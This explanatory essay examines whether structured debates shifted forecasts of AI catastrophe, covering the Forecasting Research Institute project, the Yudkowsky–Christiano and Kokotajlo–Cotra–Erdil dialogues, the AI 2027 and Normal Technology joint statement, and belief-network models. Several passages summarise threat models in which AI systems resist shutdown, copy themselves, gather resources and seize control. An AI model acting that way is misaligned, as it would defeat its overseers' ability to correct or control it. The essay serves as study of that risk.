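In another thread, a moderator argued to Blake that an AI system could pursue almost any purpose more easily with more resources, and that people might die as a side effect. Blake replied that an AI might want nothing more than a quiet place, a few solar panels and some higher mathematics. A second moderator asked whether Blake would worry more if an AI system, told to do something harmless such as booking a table, tried to copy itself and gather resources. Blake said that proof of real physical harm from this kind of behaviour would "move the needle marginally", and noted having already accepted that some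 such risk was plausible. If Blake's forecast already allowed for the argument, hearing it again gave no reason to change the forecast.

### Forecasts before and after

The table gives each group's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at the start and end of the project.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
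| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to about 19.9, or by a fifth. In log-odds:

start: ln( (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.001 / 0.999) ) = ln 333 ≈ 5.81

end: ln( (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.0012 / 0.9988) ) = ln 208 ≈ 5.34

Measured in log-odds, the gap between the two groups narrowed by about 8%. The skeptics account for about two-fifths of that narrowing, because their rise from 0.10% to 0.12% is a relative increase of one-fifth. In percentage points, nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group.

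Rosenberg and colleagues call the result mild convergence, but even that depends on which average is used. Judged by the mean, both groups became less worried, and the gap between them barely changed, from about 4.29 to 4.21 in log-odds. With 11 people in each group, one or two forecasts can determine whether an average rises or falls.

The individual changes are more informative. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six changing the same way would have been about 1 in 32. Something probably influenced them to lower their forecasts, but it could as easily have been the news as the skeptics.

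These falls varied a lot in size. One participant went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and a third from 21% to 18%. Since the group's mean fell by 4.6 points, the falls must add up to about 51 points, and the first participant accounted for 30 of them.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, which suggests no shared direction of change. A sixth raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The lowest skeptical forecast was one in a billion at the start and one in a million at the end, so whoever gave the first figure must have raised it at least a thousandfold. In log-odds, that increase is larger than the gap between the two groups' medians, though it may be the typing correction. The highest skeptical forecast fell from 3% to 2%, and that change alone is enough to explain the fall in the group's mean.

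The two groups' estimates of AI risk never overlapped, but the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant were only one percentage point apart at the start and less than half a point apart at the end.

Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts. When Isch and colleagues asked scholars whether their own adversarial collaborations had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The two studies measured different things, so the higher rate in the AI study doesn't necessarily show that its participants were more flexible. The AI study counted any revision of a forecast as an update, however small, whereas the scholars reported whether somebody had changed their mind about a theory.

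The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap. The organisers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median rose to 1%, which fits their view that killing everybody is much harder than killing most people. The concerned group's median was 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from more than 100 to 1 on the main question to 32 to 1, but the difference grew to 31 percentage points.

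### The reasons participants gave

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the response to AI from governments and the public. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 a couple of weeks before the project began, and regulators and journalists were paying far more attention to AI than they had a few months earlier. The participant who went from 60% to 30% attributed the change partly to a shift in public opinion that made a slowdown in AI research more likely, and mentioned the May statement on extinction risk. The participant who went from 25% to 20% said influential people had taken the risk even more seriously than expected.

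These reasons matter a lot to the result because the three participants' falls add up to 38 points, about three-quarters of the group's total.

The third participant is a less clear case. They went from 21% to 18% and said the main cause was thinking more deeply about regulation, which had played little part in their original estimate. News could have prompted that, but so could the skeptics, who argued throughout the project that people would react to a growing threat. Blake, for instance, complained in a call that the other side focused on the technology and neglected the people who would be making decisions about it. A participant might take in this argument, later read news that supports it, and remember only the news.

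Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which bears on a favourite argument of the concerned group, that the arrival of a more intelligent species tends to be bad for the others. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". The project's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a world where AI systems take control but leave humanity alive, so this person's forecast could fall without their becoming less worried about the future. The last gave no reason.

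The other side's arguments may have shifted the views of two or three of the six, but nobody named those arguments as the main cause in the explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues quote.

The explanations themselves may also be unreliable. When the organisers asked the concerned participants how they would react if governments adopted particular AI policies by 2030, they often expected to change their forecasts very little. Within weeks, some of them had lowered their forecasts, citing government attention to AI as a reason. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these responses look inconsistent. A broad change in public attitudes may be more informative than any single law. Alternatively, people may be bad at predicting what will change their minds, or at working out afterwards what did, as Kahneman suspected.

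### What the missing comparison group leaves uncertain

The project had no comparison group, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention this among the limitations they list. The institute had well over a hundred other forecasters from the XPT. If it had asked a dozen superforecasters and a dozen worried experts from this group for the same forecast on 1 April and 31 May, without inviting them to the debates, it could have separated the project's effect from that of the very unusual events that spring.

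If the worried experts outside the project had also lowered their forecasts by about five points, the debates would have had no measurable effect on the concerned group, and the participants who credited the news would be right. If the outsiders' forecasts had not changed, the project would have caused the drop, and those participants would be mistaken. The outsiders might even have become more worried, since GPT-4 was evidence that AI was improving quickly. In that case, the debates would have reduced the concerned group's forecasts by more than the measured drop.

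The same doubt applies to the skeptics, most of whose changes may be no more than random variation in their answers.

The main finding, that the debates did not bring the groups much closer together, is more secure than the explanation of the small changes. The debates could have done so without the forecasts showing it only if the news had pushed the groups apart by nearly as much. But the participants' stated reasons suggest that the news they cited moved concerned people towards the skeptics.

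### Whether each side understood the other

If people disagree because they misunderstand each other, their forecasts should converge once they can state the other side's case. The organisers tested this mainly with a survey after the project, which asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

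The lists match well. The skeptics' own arguments came under six headings:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- There isn't much evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people.
- Humans will probably work out how to control AI.
- 2100 is too soon.

The concerned group's summary covered the first three and a version of the fifth. Some members of the group also touched on what an AI would want.

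The concerned group argued that AI was progressing fast, that past events are a poor guide to a technology this new, and that competition would make developers careless. They also thought nobody knew how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and that systems with almost any goal would probably seek resources and resist being switched off, a tendency called instrumental convergence. The skeptics reproduced all of these arguments, and Blake wrote part of the answer in the voice of an exasperated opponent who complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

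The skeptics' summary left out one of the concerned group's headings, that human survival would require many things to go right. This argument has the same form as the skeptics' own first argument. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and get a small number, and concerned participants get a small number by doing the same for the steps that lead to safety. The skeptics also added an argument that the concerned group rarely used for itself, that people should take precautions against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

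This was a fairly easy test of understanding, because someone can write an accurate one-line summary without seeing why anybody finds the argument convincing. The organisers judged the match themselves instead of asking each side to mark the other's summaries. They also ran the survey only at the end, so it can't show that the project improved anyone's understanding. Participants who had already spent months on the XPT, or years in AI safety, might have done as well on the first day.

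The organisers asked participants for their general opinion of the other group, but not whether that group understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some complained that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed for lack of engagement or understanding, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer for understanding, given how the test worked. They have a better case on engagement, since the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on a single subject and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points, which makes it harder to argue that they needed more time.

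### Agreement over a thousand years

After one participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, the organisers surveyed everyone on what AI might do over the next thousand years. They listed six bad outcomes. Three were extinction through human misuse of AI, through an AI system's deliberate action, and by accident. The fourth was a halving of the world's population. The last two were a collapse in human well-being, caused either by misuse or by the AI systems themselves. A collapse meant that people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

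The table gives the median probability that at least one of the six would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to almost 40%, because the medians of separate answers need not sum to the median of the total. With either figure, the two groups have fairly similar estimates for the next thousand years, even though their estimates of catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The concerned group places nearly all the risk before 2100, while the skeptics place most of it later.

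The organisers ran the survey only once, so this agreement doesn't show that the groups converged, and nobody knows whether they would have answered differently in April. The groups also agreed less closely than the medians suggest, since the skeptics' median for escaping all six outcomes was higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned group. People who have very little idea what the year 2800 will be like may give middling answers for that reason alone, and participants on both sides stressed how speculative their long-range forecasts were.

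The two groups also worried about different outcomes, which the total does not show. The concerned group's median probability that an AI system would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For accidental extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The skeptics gave a higher probability that human misuse of AI would badly damage well-being by then, at 4% compared with the concerned group's 2%. Much of the skeptics' worry was about harm that humanity would survive.

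The groups also disagreed widely about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The organisers defined this as the point when AI would be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics' date is surprising because, like the concerned group, they thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. In three follow-up calls, the organisers asked skeptics what they expected to happen in the centuries between 2100 and that date. The skeptics thought a few important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills, which it would need to control much of the world, to develop more slowly than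 its mental ones. Two said AI could learn only so much from text, and that they would change their view of its progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

The skeptics also doubted that people would use powerful AI as soon as they had it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that cost, a collective decision or something else would keep it from wide use. The concerned group's median was 4%. The skeptics' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 2%, compared with 43% for the concerned group. Every skeptic's forecast on this question was lower than every concerned participant's.

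Some participants did not think it would be bad for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world, so forecasting an early date for this isn't always a sign of alarm. Low forecasts did not always mean that skeptics were calm, since many of them described their own figures as worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. If other skeptics felt the same, Karger's guess that the two sides could agree on policy without agreeing on probabilities would be right, but the project collected forecasts about catastrophe and did not test his guess.

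## Written and recorded dialogues between researchers

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued under aliases, and staff collected their forecasts on fixed dates. The best-known writers on AI risk have mostly argued under their own names, in blog posts, chat logs and podcasts, where nobody records a forecast unless the speakers think to do so. Some of them reported changes, usually in their understanding of the other person or in when they expected powerful AI. Very few gave a probability of catastrophe both before and after the discussion.

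### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson in front of thousands of blog readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which people build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everybody else behind.

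Thirteen years later, in an online chat with Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems safe, Yudkowsky said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he had predicted, and he counted this as being wrong (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He was thinking of systems such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He complained that Hanson still hadn't noticed. If he is right, the two men ended up further apart than they began, because Yudkowsky had moved away from Hanson's position while Hanson had kept it. But an opponent is a poor witness to whether somebody has changed his mind, and Christiano told Yudkowsky in the same chat that Yudkowsky's view had done badly over those five years.

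### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff

That chat was one of several text conversations Yudkowsky held with other researchers in September 2021. He had just finished one with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. A reader's notes in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* describe a dispute over whether ideas such as recursive self-improvement are useful abstractions that apply to the real world. Yudkowsky thought they were, and Ngo thought they were wrong or at least much messier in practice. A disagreement like that is hard to put a probability on, but Christiano brought a claim that anyone could check. MIRI (2021), the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November.

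The claim came from Christiano's 2018 essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with his estimate of 3% to 4% for recent growth. If he is right, people will live through several years of very fast growth before any AI system can overpower them. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI system killed everyone within seconds.

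Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress was that somebody always builds a slightly worse version first. Because developers want their systems to be useful, that version should be nearly as useful and make its owners rich. If someone could raise the money to train a system capable of taking over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier and still earned enormous profits. He expected AI research to speed up in the same gradual way. AI would double the pace of the whole field, then the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three.

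Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in what something can do. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 more on average, but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.001. He said self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold between one version and the next. He also doubted that the earlier versions would do much for economic growth, because regulators would hold them back. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend years getting permission to sell it.

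Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their usefulness, whereas AI developers do select for it. He thought AlphaGo looked like a leap because a large laboratory had entered a field previously left to individual programmers, and that nobody could make a similar leap in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought the important work might happen outside such an industry, as the Wright brothers' did. Each could explain the other's examples, so they needed a prediction on which they differed.

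Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of two hours looking for a bet. Christiano opened by offering bets on 2025. Their best candidate was revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two, and he offered to bet on anything except Christiano's specific path. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would end up above or below a threshold, but doubted they could find one. They considered paying Christiano if revenue followed a smooth curve and Yudkowsky if it was jumpy, but could not say how to measure jumpiness. They also thought the test would be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities leapt, and competition might keep its makers' revenue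 far below its value to users.

Next they tried economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said his model did not rule this out, but he would concede that it looked more like Christiano's view than his own if the growth came from AI and was not a rebound from the pandemic. This was the nearest they came to a bet, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world ended, while Christiano could win at any time. Christiano asked what Yudkowsky's view predicted that people could observe earlier. Its distinctive prediction was about when an AI system would become general enough to improve itself, which Yudkowsky expected to happen shortly before the end of the world, perhaps six months before in some scenarios.

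Christiano's "main update from this conversation" was about Yudkowsky's opinions and did not change Christiano's own forecast. He now understood that Yudkowsky thought someone could appear from nowhere with an AI model that ended the world, but did not expect anyone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable one. Christiano still called Yudkowsky's account of how the end would come "bonkers". He suggested that they not settle on a bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed. Neither man gave a probability of catastrophe at the start or end of the conversation.

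Settling the bet might not have changed their views of the risk. Yudkowsky considered several ways Christiano could be right about the economy and concluded each time that everyone would still die, so the speed of takeoff was not a crux for his view of the risk. It did matter for what the years beforehand would be like for people, and for whether he or Christiano had the better forecasting record, which they argued about at some length. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 20 September, Christiano began by saying he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

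### Three forecasters on when AI will replace remote workers

In *AI Timelines* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Habryka asked three people who had each spent hundreds of hours forecasting AI progress to write to one another for three hours. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Habryka began by asking when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

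Kokotajlo and Cotra used roughly the same method. They estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, treated better algorithms as a reduction in that amount, and asked when developers would be able to afford it. Cotra thought the early systems would need larger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, because language models were still bad at learning unfamiliar things and coping with strange inputs. She also noted that impressive laboratory results had turned into useful products more slowly than she expected. Kokotajlo said he had been wrong about this, but that it pushed his forecast back by only a few years.

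Much of their remaining disagreement was about the next few years, when developers could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. After that, they would have to wait for new factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably replace remote workers before that point, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% is about one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought that was basically right.

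Erdil disagreed about how far to trust the method. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered, and said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of this. The other 50% was for the possibility that they had missed something, in which case he saw no clear path to such systems and expected a long wait. He was generally suspicious of arguments with wild conclusions, and Kokotajlo thought this suspicion was a poor guide to the truth. Kokotajlo called this a crux and said he wasn't sure how to make progress on it, so they moved on.

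They did find a crux they could test. Erdil and Cotra both thought that AI systems were much worse than people at transferring skills to new kinds of tasks. Cotra expected systems that could code by something like instinct but could not quickly pick up an unrelated skill. She asked Erdil about a system trained on several types of video game and then given a type it had never seen. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards her view if, in 2025, such a system played decently after an hour. Strong transfer would also have moved Cotra towards dates like Kokotajlo's. But Kokotajlo did not think his forecast depended on transfer, so a failed test would not have changed it. Transfer was therefore a crux for Erdil and Cotra, but not a double crux between any two people who disagreed about it.

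Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage scenario running from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, and asked how likely each of them would consider AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen. The table gives their answers.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
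| 2. It becomes a popular assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model plays some unfamiliar games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions use one like a coworker, and AI researchers' productivity roughly doubles | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The answers suggest that the three agreed quite closely about how strong the evidence would be, up to the fourth stage. Seeing all four stages would have multiplied Kokotajlo's odds of early AGI by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. They disagreed about the starting probability. After seeing the same four stages of progress, Kokotajlo and Erdil would both have been more confident of early AGI, but 60 percentage points apart instead of 44. In log-odds the gap would also have grown, from about 2.8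 to 3.0.

Erdil's estimate rose from 30% to 95% at the fifth stage, which he had read as AI running a laboratory by itself. He said that if AI did the research and people still did everything else, he would be far below 95% and might barely have moved from the fourth stage, so the gap may not close there as it appears to. All three found the stages somewhat vague or hard to judge. Kokotajlo later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median was a year later.

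At the end, Habryka wrote a summary of the disagreements, and all three approved it as an accurate description of their views. He did not collect a second set of forecasts that day.

Participants and readers returned to the discussion in about early 2025 and gave some later figures in the comments under *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was still 2027. Erdil had cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter and now resembled those of Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who placed himself about halfway between her 2023 position and Kokotajlo's. On the ratio scale Greenblatt used, halfway between 4 and 13 years is about 7.

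The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians had thus narrowed from 36 years to about 28. The ratio had not narrowed, because Erdil's median was 30 years away, still at least ten times as far off as Kokotajlo's, which was two or three years away. Cotra had moved most, toward Kokotajlo. The main reason she gave was that AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Erdil mentioned the companies' revenue. Neither credited the arguments in the dialogue, though the dialogue may have helped them notice what the new evidence meant.

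These figures concern dates and energy use, not danger. Habryka, who chose the questions, called them far from perfect stand-ins for questions about risk. Cotra mentioned in passing that her doubts about transfer also made her less worried than the people at MIRI, since a specialised system could speed up research without being good at everything. The change in her median date doesn't show how much of that reassurance remained.

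Kokotajlo and Erdil later worked out a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments that he could not run without engineers. He thought that within 4 years AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them for him. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position if it happened within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. They bet no money. Unlike Yudkowsky and Christiano's growth bet, this one has a known date, in late 2027, on which either man could win.

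Kokotajlo and others have since run versions of the scenario exercise several times. He reported that participants found the discussion less valuable than having to write out their own median scenario. Greenblatt had heard that people liked these sessions but was not sure how many had changed their minds. The writer of a later comment, apparently also Kokotajlo, judged that the world had reached roughly the fourth stage, a few months behind schedule. According to the table, the three should then have put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 90%, 75% and 30%.

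### The joint statement of 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. That month Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both were widely read, and readers tended to treat them as opposites. In July CSET held a workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

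Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had attended, wrote up what they agreed on. The five named authors revised his draft until each was satisfied with it, and published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement. For example, they all thought that AI systems might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that such systems might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

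Agreements of this sort are weaker than they look, because two people who give an event a 15% and an 85% chance can both sign a statement that it is possible. The text shows such a difference on one point, the arrival of strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do. All five said it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", and their median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

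When *AI 2027* came out, those medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and seven months later they were two, four and two years later. This brought the team closer to Kapoor and Narayanan, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not mention having been persuaded. A later date for strong AGI need not mean a lower estimate of the danger when it comes, and nobody on either side gave a figure for that danger.

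The more useful agreement was conditional. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI would behave much like a normal technology until strong AGI was near. These concessions showed that the two sides disagreed about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory without slow feedback from the real world. This is almost the reverse of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, where both camps expected very capable AI by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would be catastrophic.

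Kapoor and Narayanan had also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI systems became able to improve themselves. They did not expect such systems to reach superintelligence, because they thought the real bottlenecks lay outside the technical design. The five said they were still working together on ways to tell which future was coming. But Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology after their essay, ran a guide explaining why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

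The five agreed most clearly about policy. They wanted independent auditors to assess the most advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure, and thought rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. This fits Karger's guess that people with very different forecasts can support the same measures, although without risk estimates it isn't clear how different their forecasts were.

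Their reasons also differed. All five thought that researchers had not yet solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and expectations, and that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan expected other controls to help manage the effects of AI, while the *AI 2027* team expected those controls to fail as systems became superhuman. The shared policies suit the years before strong AGI, and the two sides could disagree about the measures that would matter most to the *AI 2027* team.

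### A student who went from 3% to 8%

Individuals sometimes change their estimates substantially. In July 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, raised his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 3% to 8% during an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. The episode's description (Doom Debates, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, 2025) calls this one of the biggest changes of belief the host, Liron Shapira, had witnessed on the show.

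The change was five percentage points, the same as the fall in the concerned group's median during the Forecasting Research Institute's project, from 25% to 20%. In log-odds it was more than three times as large:

Robins: ln( (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.03 / 0.97) ) ≈ 1.03

concerned group: ln( (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.20 / 0.80) ) ≈ 0.29

Shapira structured the interview around eleven reasons people give for not worrying about AI, which the show calls stops on the "Doom Train". For most of these, he asked how much weight Robins gave the argument. They argued longest about whether a more intelligent system would naturally be more moral. Shapira brought up psychopaths, who can be intelligent without being good, and Robins lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15–20%.

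That was his first large change, but his final figure depended more on how much he trusted other people. The arguments about AI had brought Robins to 38%. He then reduced this to 3%, dividing the odds by about 20, because past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters thought humanity would be fine, and neither AI insiders nor government officials seemed concerned. After Shapira challenged these reasons, particularly the idea that insiders know something reassuring, Robins became less willing to defer to people who weren't worried. He revised his estimate to 8%, which divides the odds at 38% by about 7. Participants in the XPT could also have deferred, since each group could see that the other disagreed, but they mostly kept their own estimates.

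The episode is a poor basis for generalising. The show's stated mission is to make the public aware that AI may soon cause human extinction, and its host advocates that view. He chose the guest, argued with him, wrote or approved the description, and put the guest's change in the title. An episode in which the guest stayed at 3% would have a different title and probably fewer listeners. By the show's own account, most guests move less than this one did.

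Robins also reported these figures himself, to Shapira, who had just spent an hour trying to raise them. He may have sincerely believed 8% at the time and returned to 3% a week later, when Shapira was no longer questioning him. He was also quite different from the experts who debated one another for eight weeks in 2023. He was a student who had already written about the Doom Train and put numbers on his reasons, and the episode notes credit a paper by the AI company Anthropic with changing his view of one of them. Because he had itemised his reasons and had no career built on the answer, he was about as easy to persuade as a well-informed person can be.

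## Argument maps and belief networks of the AI risk debate

Liam Robins could say which of his reasons had changed because he had listed them and put numbers on them. A belief network is a diagram that does this for a whole argument. Each node is a claim, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The probability of the conclusion is calculated from the others. Several teams have mapped the AI risk debate in roughly this way since 2019, mostly hoping to make disagreements more productive. None reported people's beliefs before and after they used the map.

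### An invented example

Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on a network of three claims. The first is that powerful AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend (misalignment). The second is that an AI system will cause a serious public accident, which would serve as a warning. The third is that AI will cause a catastrophe. Arrows run from misalignment to the other two claims, and from the warning to the catastrophe.

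Ruth and Omar agree that a warning is 60% likely if AI is misaligned and 10% likely if it isn't, since AI can cause accidents in other ways. Both think a catastrophe can't happen without misalignment. If AI is misaligned, they think a catastrophe is 10% likely after a warning, because people would react, and 50% likely without one. They differ only on how likely misalignment is, which Ruth puts at 80% and Omar at 10%.

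P(catastrophe, given misalignment) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 26%

Ruth: 0.8 × 0.26 = 20.8%

Omar: 0.1 × 0.26 = 2.6%

Misalignment is a double crux for them, and settling it would move both to 26% or both to zero. They may not be able to settle it in time, but they can use Bayes' rule to work out how to react to a warning.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, now | 80% | 10% |
| Misalignment, after a warning | 96% | 40% |
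| Catastrophe, now | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| Catastrophe, after a warning | 9.6% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, if they learn no warning will come | 32% | 2.4% |

A warning would make Omar more worried and Ruth less worried. It is evidence of misalignment, but it also makes people react, and Ruth was already so sure of misalignment that the reaction matters more to her. If no warning came, their views would move further apart. Few people would work this out without writing the numbers down.

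Neither of them has a reason to change their mind today unless the calculation contradicts a forecast they have already made. If Omar had been telling people the risk was 0.1%, the figure implied by his own inputs would be 26 times as high. It might be reasonable for him to raise his forecast, lower one of the inputs or object that the diagram leaves something out.

### The 2019 diagram of key hypotheses

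In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, an annotated diagram of about fifteen hypotheses. Each is written as a question, with arrows from the answers to the dangers and research strategies they favour. One question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal. Answering yes gives readers more reason to fear a disaster that nobody sees coming and to want something close to a proof that the system is safe, while answering no makes it easier to plan to fix problems as they appear. Readers can also put off answering until researchers understand the question better.

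The diagram has no probabilities, so nobody could use it to calculate a forecast the way Ruth and Omar did. Cottier and Shah described the arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations" and warned readers not to follow them blindly.

They thanked eight people for comments on drafts, including Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky two years later. They expected the diagram to reduce confusion and hoped it would help researchers find their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They did not report asking the eight commenters, or any readers, what they believed before or after seeing the diagram.

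The diagram also left out some of the claims that outsiders dispute most. Cottier and Shah omitted premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the idea that a system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Robins and Shapira argued longest about a version of that premise. A commenter pointed out that the diagram also omitted the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default. The diagram may have helped AI safety researchers understand one another, but it did not include the objection raised by Blake, the skeptic who thought the other side neglected human decision-makers.

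### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Cottier then joined a larger team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, that wanted to turn the diagram into a working model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year. The team published its work in a series of posts from 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

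The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about AI. It then covers how developers might build AI with human-level abilities, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training might produce systems with goals of their own. The team then added research that might prevent this. The model ends with two kinds of disaster, one in which an AI system or group of systems gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and one in which people gradually lose control.

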